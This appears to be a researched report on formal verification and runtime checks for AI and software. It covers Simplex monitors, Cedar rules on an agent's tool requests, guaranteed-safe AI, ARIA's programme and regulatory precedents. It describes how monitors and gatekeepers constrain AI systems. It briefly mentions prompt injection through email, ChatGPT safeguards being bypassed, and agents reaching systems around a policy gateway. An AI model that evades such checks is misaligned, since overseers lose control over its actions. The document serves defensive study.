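A neural network is a long calculation whose behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To verify a property of the network, someone specifies a range for each input and a condition that the output must meet. A tool then tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every combination of inputs within those ranges, or to find a combination for which it doesn't.

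One common method tracks the range of possible values through each step of the calculation. Suppose a tiny network computes *h* = max(0, 2*x* − 1) and then *y* = 1 − *h*, for any *x* between 0.4 and 0.6. Then 2*x* − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, *h* between 0 and 0.2, and *y* between 0.8 and 1. This proves that *y* is at least 0.8 for all of the infinitely many possible values of *x*.

In larger networks, the ranges often become too wide to prove anything. If *x* lies in a range 0.2 wide, the simplest version of the method puts *x* − *x* between −0.2 and 0.2, because it does not track that both terms are the same number. Tools can split the inputs into smaller ranges and check each one, but the number of ranges can grow exponentially.

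*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) covers 13 tools and 3,618 test problems. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, though the tools did not necessarily solve every problem about it. Most of the others are far smaller. A network for avoiding aircraft collisions has 13,000 parameters, and two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have 68,000 to 76,000. By comparison, Qwen3-32B, the model Verint chose for customer service, has about 32 billion.

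Specifying correct behavior is a bigger obstacle to verification than the size of the system. A typical property requires an image to keep its label when every pixel changes slightly, but doesn't require the original label to be correct. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that if we could define correctness precisely, we probably wouldn't need a neural network.

### A simple controller that takes over

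Control engineers often have to rely on something they can't verify, such as a human pilot. Their solution, the Simplex architecture, leaves the unverified controller in charge most of the time. A monitor checks each command, and a simple verified controller takes over when a command would bring the system too close to a limit.

Consider a car that an AI model drives towards a wall. If the car is *d* metres away, travels at *v* metres per second and can brake at *a* metres per second squared, it can stop in time as long as

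*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*).

At 20 metres per second, with *a* = 8, the car needs 25 metres to stop. Every tenth of a second, the monitor calculates where the model's next command would put the car. If the car is 30 metres from the wall, a command to keep the same speed would leave 28 metres, so the monitor allows it. At 26 metres, the same command would leave only 24, so the monitor rejects it and the backup controller brakes.

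The proof shows that any command the monitor allows leaves the car able to stop before the wall, and that braking from such a position keeps it able to stop. A car that starts out able to do so therefore never hits the wall. The proof doesn't depend on how the model chooses its commands, so it still holds if the owner installs a different model, even a malicious one.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue by a system of this kind. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The F-16s had received the system as a retrofit less than two years earlier. Its engineers had verified the recovery manoeuvre in advance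 by checking it against requirements, a process that need not involve a machine-checked proof.

The backup can even be legacy software. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup controller uses control laws from the older 747. The newer controller is more capable but should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the backup can handle.

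Tests with neural networks have been smaller. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024), neural networks flew drones that imitated spacecraft while a monitor enforced limits on position and speed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that even the backup controller need not be verified if the monitor also checks its plans. In its case study, groups of F-16s provably avoided collisions although their neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests on a real F-16 of a method that adjusts unsafe commands slightly instead of switching controllers. The method is meant for human or AI operators, but a human flew the tests.

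The method needs reliable sensors and a safe fallback. Hobbs and colleagues warn that if a navigation sensor fails, the F-16's system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system has to detect such failures and stay off. It must also avoid false alarms. One pilot said that a single unnecessary manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

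### Checking an agent's tool requests

An AI agent acts by sending tool requests, which are structured messages asking other software to do something, such as open a record. A policy engine can check each request before anything happens. Amazon's Cedar is one example. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, a Cedar rule permits or forbids a principal (whoever is asking) to perform an action on a resource, possibly under further conditions. A hospital might write:

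```
permit (principal is Assistant,
        action == Action::"readRecord",
        resource is Record)
when { resource.patient == context.patient };
```

This rule lets the assistant open a patient's record only during that patient's appointment. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so if hidden instructions in an email cause the model to request another patient's record, the request fails.

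AI can help write the rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's written instructions and tool descriptions into Cedar rules, and revises them until they pass a set of checks. One check rejects rules that mention nonexistent tools or attributes. But a valid Cedar rule can permit too much, so people still need to read the rules.

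The rules also cover only the information in the request. Cedar cannot check whether a letter gives the right dose. It cannot detect that an agent has opened 10,000 records in one night unless other software counts them and supplies the total. The name of the current patient must come from software the hospital trusts, because the model could supply any name.

Information can also leak through a series of permitted requests. Suppose the assistant reads Anna's record during her appointment and keeps a note. During Ben's appointment, it writes him a letter that includes Anna's diagnosis. The rules allow both requests, because the rule for letters checks who receives the letter but not whose information is in it.

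The hospital could prevent this leak by starting a fresh copy of the assistant for each appointment, with no stored notes and access to only that patient's records. The copy that writes to Ben would then have nothing about Anna to reveal, provided nobody trained the model on patients' records. Engineers could guarantee that the assistant cannot show one patient's records to another by proving that the surrounding software enforces this separation, without proving anything about the neural network.

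### Checking what the model produces

Some results are much easier to check than to produce. Sha's example is a fast, unverified sorting program. A small verified program checks that the output contains the same items as the input, in the right order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, a slow verified program does the sorting instead, so the user always gets a correctly sorted list.

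AI-written code can work the same way if the model supplies a proof with it, and language models are well suited to doing so, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). The Lean version of zlib is the largest example here of AI writing both the program and the proof. The xv6 project proved much more, but about a kernel that people had written.

Good results are weaker evidence when they come without a proof. Over two months, Anthropic's coding agent wrote most of vibecheck, the tool that came second in the neural network competition. The competition gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, which strongly discourages guessing. But when a tool reports that a property holds, the organisers accept the answer unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a wrong answer could go unnoticed.

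Plans are harder to guarantee than programs because their success depends on what happens in the world. A checker can prove that a staff rota never puts one nurse on two wards at once, but not that every nurse will turn up.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general three-part framework for guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world.

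- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it fails.

In the car example, the braking formula is the world model, the specification is that the car must not hit the wall, and the two-step argument is the proof. The framework doesn't depend on how the AI works inside, so engineers could apply it to a system already in use.

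Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 (no model) to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. At level 3, human experts audit the whole model. Specifications range from level 0 to level 7, which would cover everything people want. One system can combine levels, for example with a precise model of its machinery and a rough one of the people around it. Because people are unpredictable, the verifier can require the system to be safe under a set of possible human behaviours.

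The guarantee weakens if the world model may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most *ε* at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, the guaranteed probability of completing 1,000 steps without an error is only 37%. To keep that probability at 99%, the chance of error per step would have to be about one in 100,000.

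### Is the world too complicated to model?

Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, and that we cannot model the most serious AI threats well enough to connect the two. To predict precisely what a new virus would do, he says, researchers would need detailed measurements of a human body and would then have to simulate its 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life.

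Even perfect software leaves many physical risks. Dickson cites an analysis that attributed about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to programming faults, and a proof about the software would not reduce the rest.

The car example has the same weakness. On ice, the car might slow at only 2 metres per second squared instead of 8, so it would need 100 metres to stop instead of 25. The proof would still be mathematically valid, but the car would hit the wall. Engineers could always assume icy roads, but the car would then have to start braking 100 metres from every obstacle. A guarantee that covers more conditions usually makes the system less useful.

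A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the proposals address narrower questions than Dickson assumes. Engineers can stop a synthesis machine from making smallpox without predicting what every DNA sequence would do to a human body. The machine can compare each order with a list of known pathogens, and engineers can prove that the comparison works for every order. This check would not stop the machine from making a new pathogen that isn't on the list.

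Steve Omohundro, who had made one of the proposals Dickson criticises, replied on LessWrong that engineers should design systems that they can verify. His main aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. Another commenter accepted that people could prove a program secure against attack, but saw no way to prove that it could never harm anything else, because its ordinary messages might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database and no proof could cover every system it might contact.

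That distinction seems right, and it limits what a guarantee added after deployment can do. Engineers can specify what must not happen to a drug pump much more easily than everything an AI agent must not do to the world. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar distinction in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk that supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety.

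Dickson also doubts that users could tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. Cryptography can partly solve this problem for hosted AI models. *Sable* (2026) concerns proofs that a server ran a particular model on a particular prompt. Earlier systems had produced such proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters, in under 15 minutes per run. But these proofs show only which model produced an answer, not whether the answer is safe, and they can't reveal a hidden change to a DNA machine.

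### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began as an attempt to put much of Dalrymple's framework into practice, with Dalrymple as its director. ARIA originally planned to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

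In May 2026 Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, explained in *Safeguarded AI* why the plan had changed. General AI models had improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also thought that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects could finish.

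In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control as a first demonstration. By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each system. The programme ends in late 2027, so it has about a year left to produce results.

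ARIA has moved from controlling what AI does towards checking the software that AI writes. Its stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the lack of political agreement, not a failure to model the world, so the move isn't strong evidence for Dickson's objection. Ammann still lists systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup as a later goal.

### Where to put the check

A proof about a neural network applies only to the version it was written for. If the proof takes three months from the model's release and the provider retires the model after nine, the proof covers only six months of use. Customers who rent a model usually can't examine its parameters, so they would depend on the provider to produce the proof.

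A check outside the model can last much longer. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers don't have to verify a monitor again when the main controller changes. A hospital could likewise keep its Cedar rules through several changes of model, as long as each new model uses the same tools. The hospital can therefore add such a check even if it is locked in to a model and installed the assistant years ago.

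The check works only if every action passes through it. If an assistant reaches twelve hospital systems through a policy engine but can also log in to a thirteenth with a nurse's password, the rules don't protect the thirteenth. To add a check once the assistant is in use, the hospital must first find every such route and close it or redirect it through the check, and each new connection adds to this work.

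Hospitals can avoid most of that cost by sending all tool requests through one gateway from the start. At first the gateway could permit every request and record what the assistant does. Staff could then use those records to write stricter rules, and later replace an unverified policy engine with a verified one without changing the model or the tools.

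## Requiring memory-safe or verified components by law and procurement

A hospital can send its AI assistant's requests through a gateway without waiting for a law, but it may not bother, because patients bear much of the harm from a break-in. Governments can change most of the terms in the condition for replacement, *C* + *R* < *sB*. Grants lower the cost of proof (*C*), liability raises the owner's share of the loss (*s*), and fines for selling unsafe software raise the cost of doing nothing.

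| Instrument | Who does what | By when | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of plans | US agencies ask makers of software for critical infrastructure to publish a memory-safety plan | End of 2025 | A published plan, which is voluntary |
| Purchasing rules | Suppliers to US national security systems must offer quantum-resistant encryption | New purchases from 1 January 2027 | Approved algorithms, or an exception |
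| Certification credit | Aircraft makers may replace some tests with proofs | Since late 2011 | A proof, plus checks on what it assumes and omits |
| Liability | Makers must compensate people in the EU whom their defective software harms | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | No fixed test, since a court decides what was defective |
| Public funding | Teams that accept a grant deliver the agreed code or proofs | Dates in each contract | Whatever the funder specifies |
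| Mandate | Makers of most digital products sold in the EU must meet basic security requirements | 11 December 2027 | Usually the maker's own assessment |

Nobody has to produce a formal proof under any of these, unless they accepted a grant to do so.

### A voluntary deadline for memory safety

*Product Security Bad Practices*, published in October 2024 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, warns software makers against starting a new product line for critical infrastructure in C or C++ when a memory-safe language would do. Under the guidance, makers of existing products should publish a memory-safety roadmap by the end of 2025, a deadline that a January 2025 revision moved from 1 January 2026. Products whose makers will stop supporting them before 2030 are exempt.

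A roadmap should explain how a software maker will remove memory errors from its most exposed code first, such as code that handles network messages or encryption. According to Industrial Cyber's *Global security agencies push for memory safe roadmaps to address software vulnerabilities*, it should also include dated phases, staff training and a plan for third-party libraries. CISA and the FBI don't expect makers to rewrite everything. A company might write new components in Rust, protect old ones with compiler or hardware checks, and later rewrite the riskiest parts. Google followed a similar plan with Android.

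The guidance is non-binding, and makers don't have to send their roadmaps to anyone. There seems to be no public count of how many met the deadline. Google's reports on Android contain much of what a roadmap should, but Google began that work around 2019, so the reports don't show that the guidance changed anything. In June 2025, CISA's *New Guidance Released Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* announced further advice on adopting memory-safe languages, which is also non-binding.

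The list could matter more in court. Livesay (2025), in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, reports that people in the industry see it as a possible starting point for software liability. If judges treated a roadmap as part of reasonable care, a company without one would find it harder to defend itself.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is binding and covers most hardware and software products sold in the EU. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026) describes two stages. The first, in force since 11 September 2026, requires makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, send details within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

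The other duties begin on 11 December 2027. New products must then reach the market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities" and with secure default settings (quoted in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*, 2025). Makers must provide free security updates, in most cases for at least five years. They can usually assess their own products, but independent bodies will check riskier ones such as firewalls and smart cards. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

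The act requires neither memory safety nor proof. Its requirements are deliberately "technology-neutral", so a company can keep selling C programs if their security is appropriate to the risk. But AI may make the rule about known vulnerabilities much stricter than its drafters expected. A company that scans its old C code with a good model may learn of hundreds of flaws that it must fix before selling the next version. That is a new reason to prefer code with few flaws, but less honest companies could avoid the repairs by not scanning.

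Technical standards will set out the detailed requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A later standard for operating systems or browsers could accept a machine-checked proof as evidence of compliance without any change to the act.

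The act does little about equipment already in use. The European Union's *Article 69 Transitional provisions* (2024) exempt products that reached the market before 11 December 2027 unless somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. If owners replace equipment at a steady rate and each item lasts *L* years, the rules would cover a share *t*/*L* of the equipment in use *t* years after that date. By December 2032 they would cover all phones, if phones last five years, but only a sixth of industrial controllers that last thirty.

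The duty to report attacks is an exception because it also covers old products and continues after the maker has stopped supporting them, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The authorities may therefore learn that attackers are exploiting an old controller that nobody has a duty to repair.

The act also excludes software that a public body writes only for its own use, so it would not cover a European counterpart of the 59-year-old American tax system. Volunteers who publish open-source code without making money from it are exempt too, but a company that builds their library into a product is responsible for that product. This raises *s* for the companies that profit from open-source code and gives them a reason to pay for a verified library, although each would still prefer that another company paid.

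EU countries cannot add their own security requirements for selling a product that the act covers, but any buyer, public or private, can set stricter conditions for its own purchases. A defence ministry or a group of hospitals could therefore require verified parsers now.

### How aviation gives credit for proof

Airliner software must meet a certification standard called DO-178. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times more on verification, mostly testing and review, than on the rest of development. Under the 1992 version of the standard, a company could offer a proof instead of tests, but it had to make its own case to the certification authority (*Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, 2011). The next version, issued in late 2011, came with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which sets out when a proof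 can replace a test.

Engineers who test a program measure which lines the tests have run. A line that never ran may reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or leftover code. Because a proof involves no test runs, DO-333 replaces this measurement with four other checks. Engineers must show that every requirement has a proof, and must justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send. They must show that the requirements specify an output for every input. They must show that no output depends on data it shouldn't. Finally, they must review the program for code that matches no requirement.

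The second check catches a common mistake. Suppose one requirement specifies what a valve must do when the pressure is below 100, and another specifies what it must do above 100. A program could satisfy both and do anything at exactly 100. The main theorem about the Lean version of zlib would also fail this check, since it doesn't specify what the compressed data should be.

Airbus has used proof in place of some tests of individual C functions on the A380, A350 and A400M. An engineer writes the requirements for each function as logical conditions, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets them. Airbus still tests timing, hardware and how the functions work together, and checks that the compiler has preserved the proven properties. Even so, the total effort fell, partly because the tool can repeat the proof automatically after a change. Dassault Aviation experimented with proof on flight-control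 programs of about 50,000 lines. One automatic method proved about 85% of the conditions it checked, and a second method handled the rest.

These are the companies' own accounts, and Moy works for AdaCore, which sells proof tools. But the reasoning is sound. Let *V* be the cost of the tests that a proof replaces. For new software, where there is nothing to replace, proof then pays if

*C* − *V* < *sB*.

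A proof that costs 100 and prevents losses of 30 to the company isn't worth buying on its own, but it is if it also replaces tests that cost 80. A regulator that already requires expensive tests can therefore encourage proof, without requiring it, by accepting it in place of those tests. This approach might suit medical devices and railways. It would give web browser makers no extra reason to use proof, because they have no compulsory tests to avoid.

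Even when a rule permits proof, companies and certification authorities need people who know how to use it. NASA therefore paid Boeing and Rockwell Collins to prepare worked examples for them, published as *DO-333 Case Studies*. AI could now write many of the proofs, and the authorities would presumably need to trust the proof checker but not the AI.

Certification cannot make up for bad requirements. Moy and Ledinot noted in 2013 that nobody had died because airliner software failed to implement its requirements correctly. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to one faulty sensor. Its designers had specified this behavior, so a proof that the code met its specification would not have prevented either crash.

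### Liability, frontier AI and proposals to require proof

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation if defective software injures them, damages their property or destroys their personal data. Businesses cannot claim, so the directive raises *s* only for some of the harm. A maker can often defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. This defence should weaken as AI makes flaws easier to find and proofs cheaper.

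No law on frontier AI in force in December 2026 requires formal proof, nor do the main bills before the US Congress. These laws and bills rely on published safety plans, incident reports, tests and outside audits. Since nobody can specify what a good answer from a model is, legislators could more reasonably require a verified check on an AI system's actions when it controls something dangerous.

Proposals for memory-safe or verified software vary greatly in scope.

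| Who proposed it | What it would cover | How strict it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley and Sastry | Software that US agencies buy | Purchasing guidelines would favour memory-safe products |
| DARPA | New and old military systems | Broad adoption of formal methods, without a legal duty |
| ARIA, in its original plan | Powerful AI systems | AI would act only through a gatekeeper that checks its outputs |
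| Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in 2023 | Powerful AI and the hardware that runs it | Hardware would run only programs with a proof that they meet its rules |

Bradley and Sastry would add the purchasing preference to the public funding they request for translating C into Rust. The preference is the easiest of the four proposals to adopt because agencies can check which language a product uses. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* argues that DARPA's tools could protect both old and new systems, and lists a programme to automate software certification. The two AI proposals would need international agreement to work well, and Ammann's doubts about reaching it in time were one reason ARIA changed its plan.

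### Four precedents

**The Orange Book.** In 1983 the US Defense Department published criteria for grading the security of computer systems, known as the Orange Book after its cover. The grades ran from D to A1, the highest. For an A1 rating, developers had to write a formal model of their security policy and a formal description of the system's design, then verify that the design followed the policy, but they did not have to prove anything about the code.

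Only a handful of products earned the A1 rating. Evaluations took years, so a product could be out of date by the time it passed. The government set the standard without promising to buy products that met it. Most government buyers needed only a much lower grade, C2, and often bought ordinary commercial systems. Digital Equipment Corporation built a system intended for A1 but cancelled it in 1990, before selling it, because it expected too few customers.

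**Ada.** In the 1970s the Pentagon was using hundreds of programming languages, which made its software expensive to maintain. It paid for a new one, Ada, which catches many errors that C does not. The Pentagon required Ada for most new software from the 1980s, and in 1990 Congress passed a similar requirement that applied where Ada was cost-effective. Many projects applied for waivers. Commercial programmers chose C and C++, so those languages had more tools and more trained people. The Pentagon dropped the requirement in 1997.

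Ada survived in aircraft and other systems where failures are very expensive, and engineers still use a version of it, SPARK, to prove properties of their code. The Pentagon's Ada mandate failed partly because the Pentagon's share of the software market was too small to make the rest of the market adopt the language. A rule favouring Rust would start from a stronger position, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon already use it by choice.

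Many old programs stored years as two digits, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. A bank's program might calculate that a loan from 1995 was minus 95 years old. Organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars, by common estimates, to repair or replace their programs in time, and few serious failures followed. Some countries that spent much less also had few failures, so part of the spending may have been unnecessary.

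The deadline was unusually effective because nobody could postpone it. An owner who did nothing would also suffer most of the damage, so *s* was close to 1. The specification was short, and an engineer could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. American regulators added pressure by examining banks and making listed companies disclose their preparations.

But the deadline mostly produced repairs. A common method, called windowing, kept two-digit years and changed how the program read them. A program might read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999, which works only until the end of 2029. The two American tax systems, now 59 and 51 years old, stayed in use through 2000 and are still running.

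**Quantum-resistant encryption.** A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today. Nobody has built one yet, but spies can collect encrypted data now and read it once one exists. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives this danger as a reason for its June executive order. The US government has set dates for replacing the vulnerable algorithms.

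| Date | US requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must be quantum-resistant |
| 1 January 2028 | Official evaluations accept only products that are fully quantum-resistant |
| End of 2030 | Equipment on national security systems should support the new algorithms, and other agencies' most important systems must use them to agree on keys |
| End of 2031 | All national security systems should be quantum-resistant, and other agencies' most important systems must use the new digital signatures |
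| 2035 | Proposed date for banning the vulnerable algorithms |

The dates for national security systems come from slides by Stern (2026) and, for evaluations, from atsec's *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*. The dates for other agencies come from a law firm's summary of the executive order, *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*. In the press, Otto (*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026) describes the order as moving the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but Matishak and Martin (*Feds*, 2026) report that agencies still have until 2035 to finish. The law firm's summary fits the second account because its 2030 and 2031 dates cover only the most important systems.

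The phases begin with purchases because new equipment is the cheapest to change. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects these systems, warns that buying equipment without the new encryption could lead to "costly hardware replacement" later. Throughout 2027, however, official evaluators will still accept products that meet only an older list of algorithms. *2027 Procurement Gate* (2026) adds that already validated products stay approved until their validation expires and that buyers can apply for waivers. The migration is better planned than the Ada mandate, but it is too early to call it a success.

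### What separated success from failure

| Precedent | Could owners or suppliers avoid it? | Was compliance easy to check? | Was there a firm date? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, top grade | Yes, most buyers accepted less | No, evaluations took years | No | A handful of products |
| Ada | Yes, through waivers | Yes | No | Dropped in 1997 |
| Year 2000 | No | Yes | Yes | Mass repair |
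| Quantum-resistant encryption | Partly | Mostly | Yes, though governments can move it | Under way |

Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. The year 2000 case also had an advantage no government can copy, because the calendar enforced the deadline. But in both failures, the government asked suppliers for something most customers didn't want, then let its own agencies buy something else.

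A requirement for verified software would probably resemble the Orange Book if it covered whole systems, and the requirements for quantum-resistant encryption if it covered a few components. Engineers can specify a parser or an encryption function precisely, check the proof by machine and replace the component through an update, but they can't do that with a hospital's entire records system.

Publicity matters too. Almost every manager had heard of the year 2000 problem by 1999. But 66% of software producers in a 2026 survey were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act, according to Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026). Greenbone has an interest in alarming producers because it sells security products, but the survey came from two open-source organisations.

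### Arguments about an early mandate

Critics of an early mandate can cite research that Anthropic published about a month before the purchasing deadline of 1 January 2027. It weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two algorithms at the centre of the new American rules. The method doesn't break either in practice, and the NSA has not changed its list. But Amazon and Microsoft have proved that their code implements ML-KEM correctly, and those proofs would be of little use if ML-KEM itself turned out to be weak. A law that named one algorithm or one verified program could oblige people to keep using it after experts had lost confidence in it.

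Legislators can reduce this danger by putting the goal in the law and the list of approved methods in a standard that experts can revise quickly. They can also require systems that let owners replace one algorithm with another, which Otto reports is now an NSA priority. The Cyber Resilience Act goes further and requires "state of the art" protection of data without naming any algorithm. That wording won't lock in a weak specification, but a maker and a regulator may disagree about whether unproved C code still meets it.

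A law that required only "a machine-checked proof" could also encourage suppliers to prove something true but useless, such as that a program never returns a negative file size. Regulators would have to approve the specification as well as the proof. They could use the completeness check in DO-333 as a model, and publishing specifications would let competitors and customers look for gaps.

Smaller firms have a different complaint, which is that they must spread the fixed cost of certification over fewer sales. A €500,000 certificate adds 50 cents to the cost of each copy if a product sells a million copies, and €500 if it sells a thousand. Cheaper proofs reduce only what firms spend on proof, not fees, paperwork or waiting. Small firms would gain more from verified components that everyone can reuse. Governments could pay for these once, as they have with much of the work on seL4, and let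 any product that uses them skip part of the assessment.

Security teams worry most about the effect on patches. If every change to a verified component needed official approval, users might wait months for an urgent fix. *2027 Procurement Gate* cites an average of 579 days in early 2024 for the official validation of encryption modules. Updating the proof need not cause much delay, given how quickly AI agents updated the one for the xv6 kernel. A sensible rule would let makers release an emergency patch at once, provided they tell users that the proof no longer covers the changed code and repair the proof within a few weeks.

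A substantially modified product counts as new under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains, so a maker might have avoided improving an old product to keep its exemption. The European Commission's final guidance of July 2026 makes routine security fixes less likely to trigger extra duties, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*. A deeper retrofit, such as putting an old controller on a verified isolation layer, may still count as a substantial modification. If so, the maker would have to bring the whole product up to the new requirements, and might leave it unprotected instead.

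Delaying a rule can also leave more unverified equipment in service. Suppose a government postpones a purchasing rule from 2027 to 2032, and its equipment lasts 30 years. At a steady rate of replacement, it will buy a sixth of its equipment during the delay, and some of that will still be running in 2061. If the cost of replacement, *R*, grows with use, much of this equipment may become too expensive to replace early. The delay matters less if retrofits stay cheap, because owners can add a verified component later.

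The case for an early rule is strongest where components are small, specifications are mature and equipment lasts for decades. Encryption in power-grid controllers meets all three conditions. The case is weak for office software, which changes often and which owners can update cheaply. For large custom systems, buyers could require proof only for the isolation layer and the parsers, and ask for documented interfaces and written specifications everywhere else. US agencies would need to add such terms soon to the contracts for their planned replacements.
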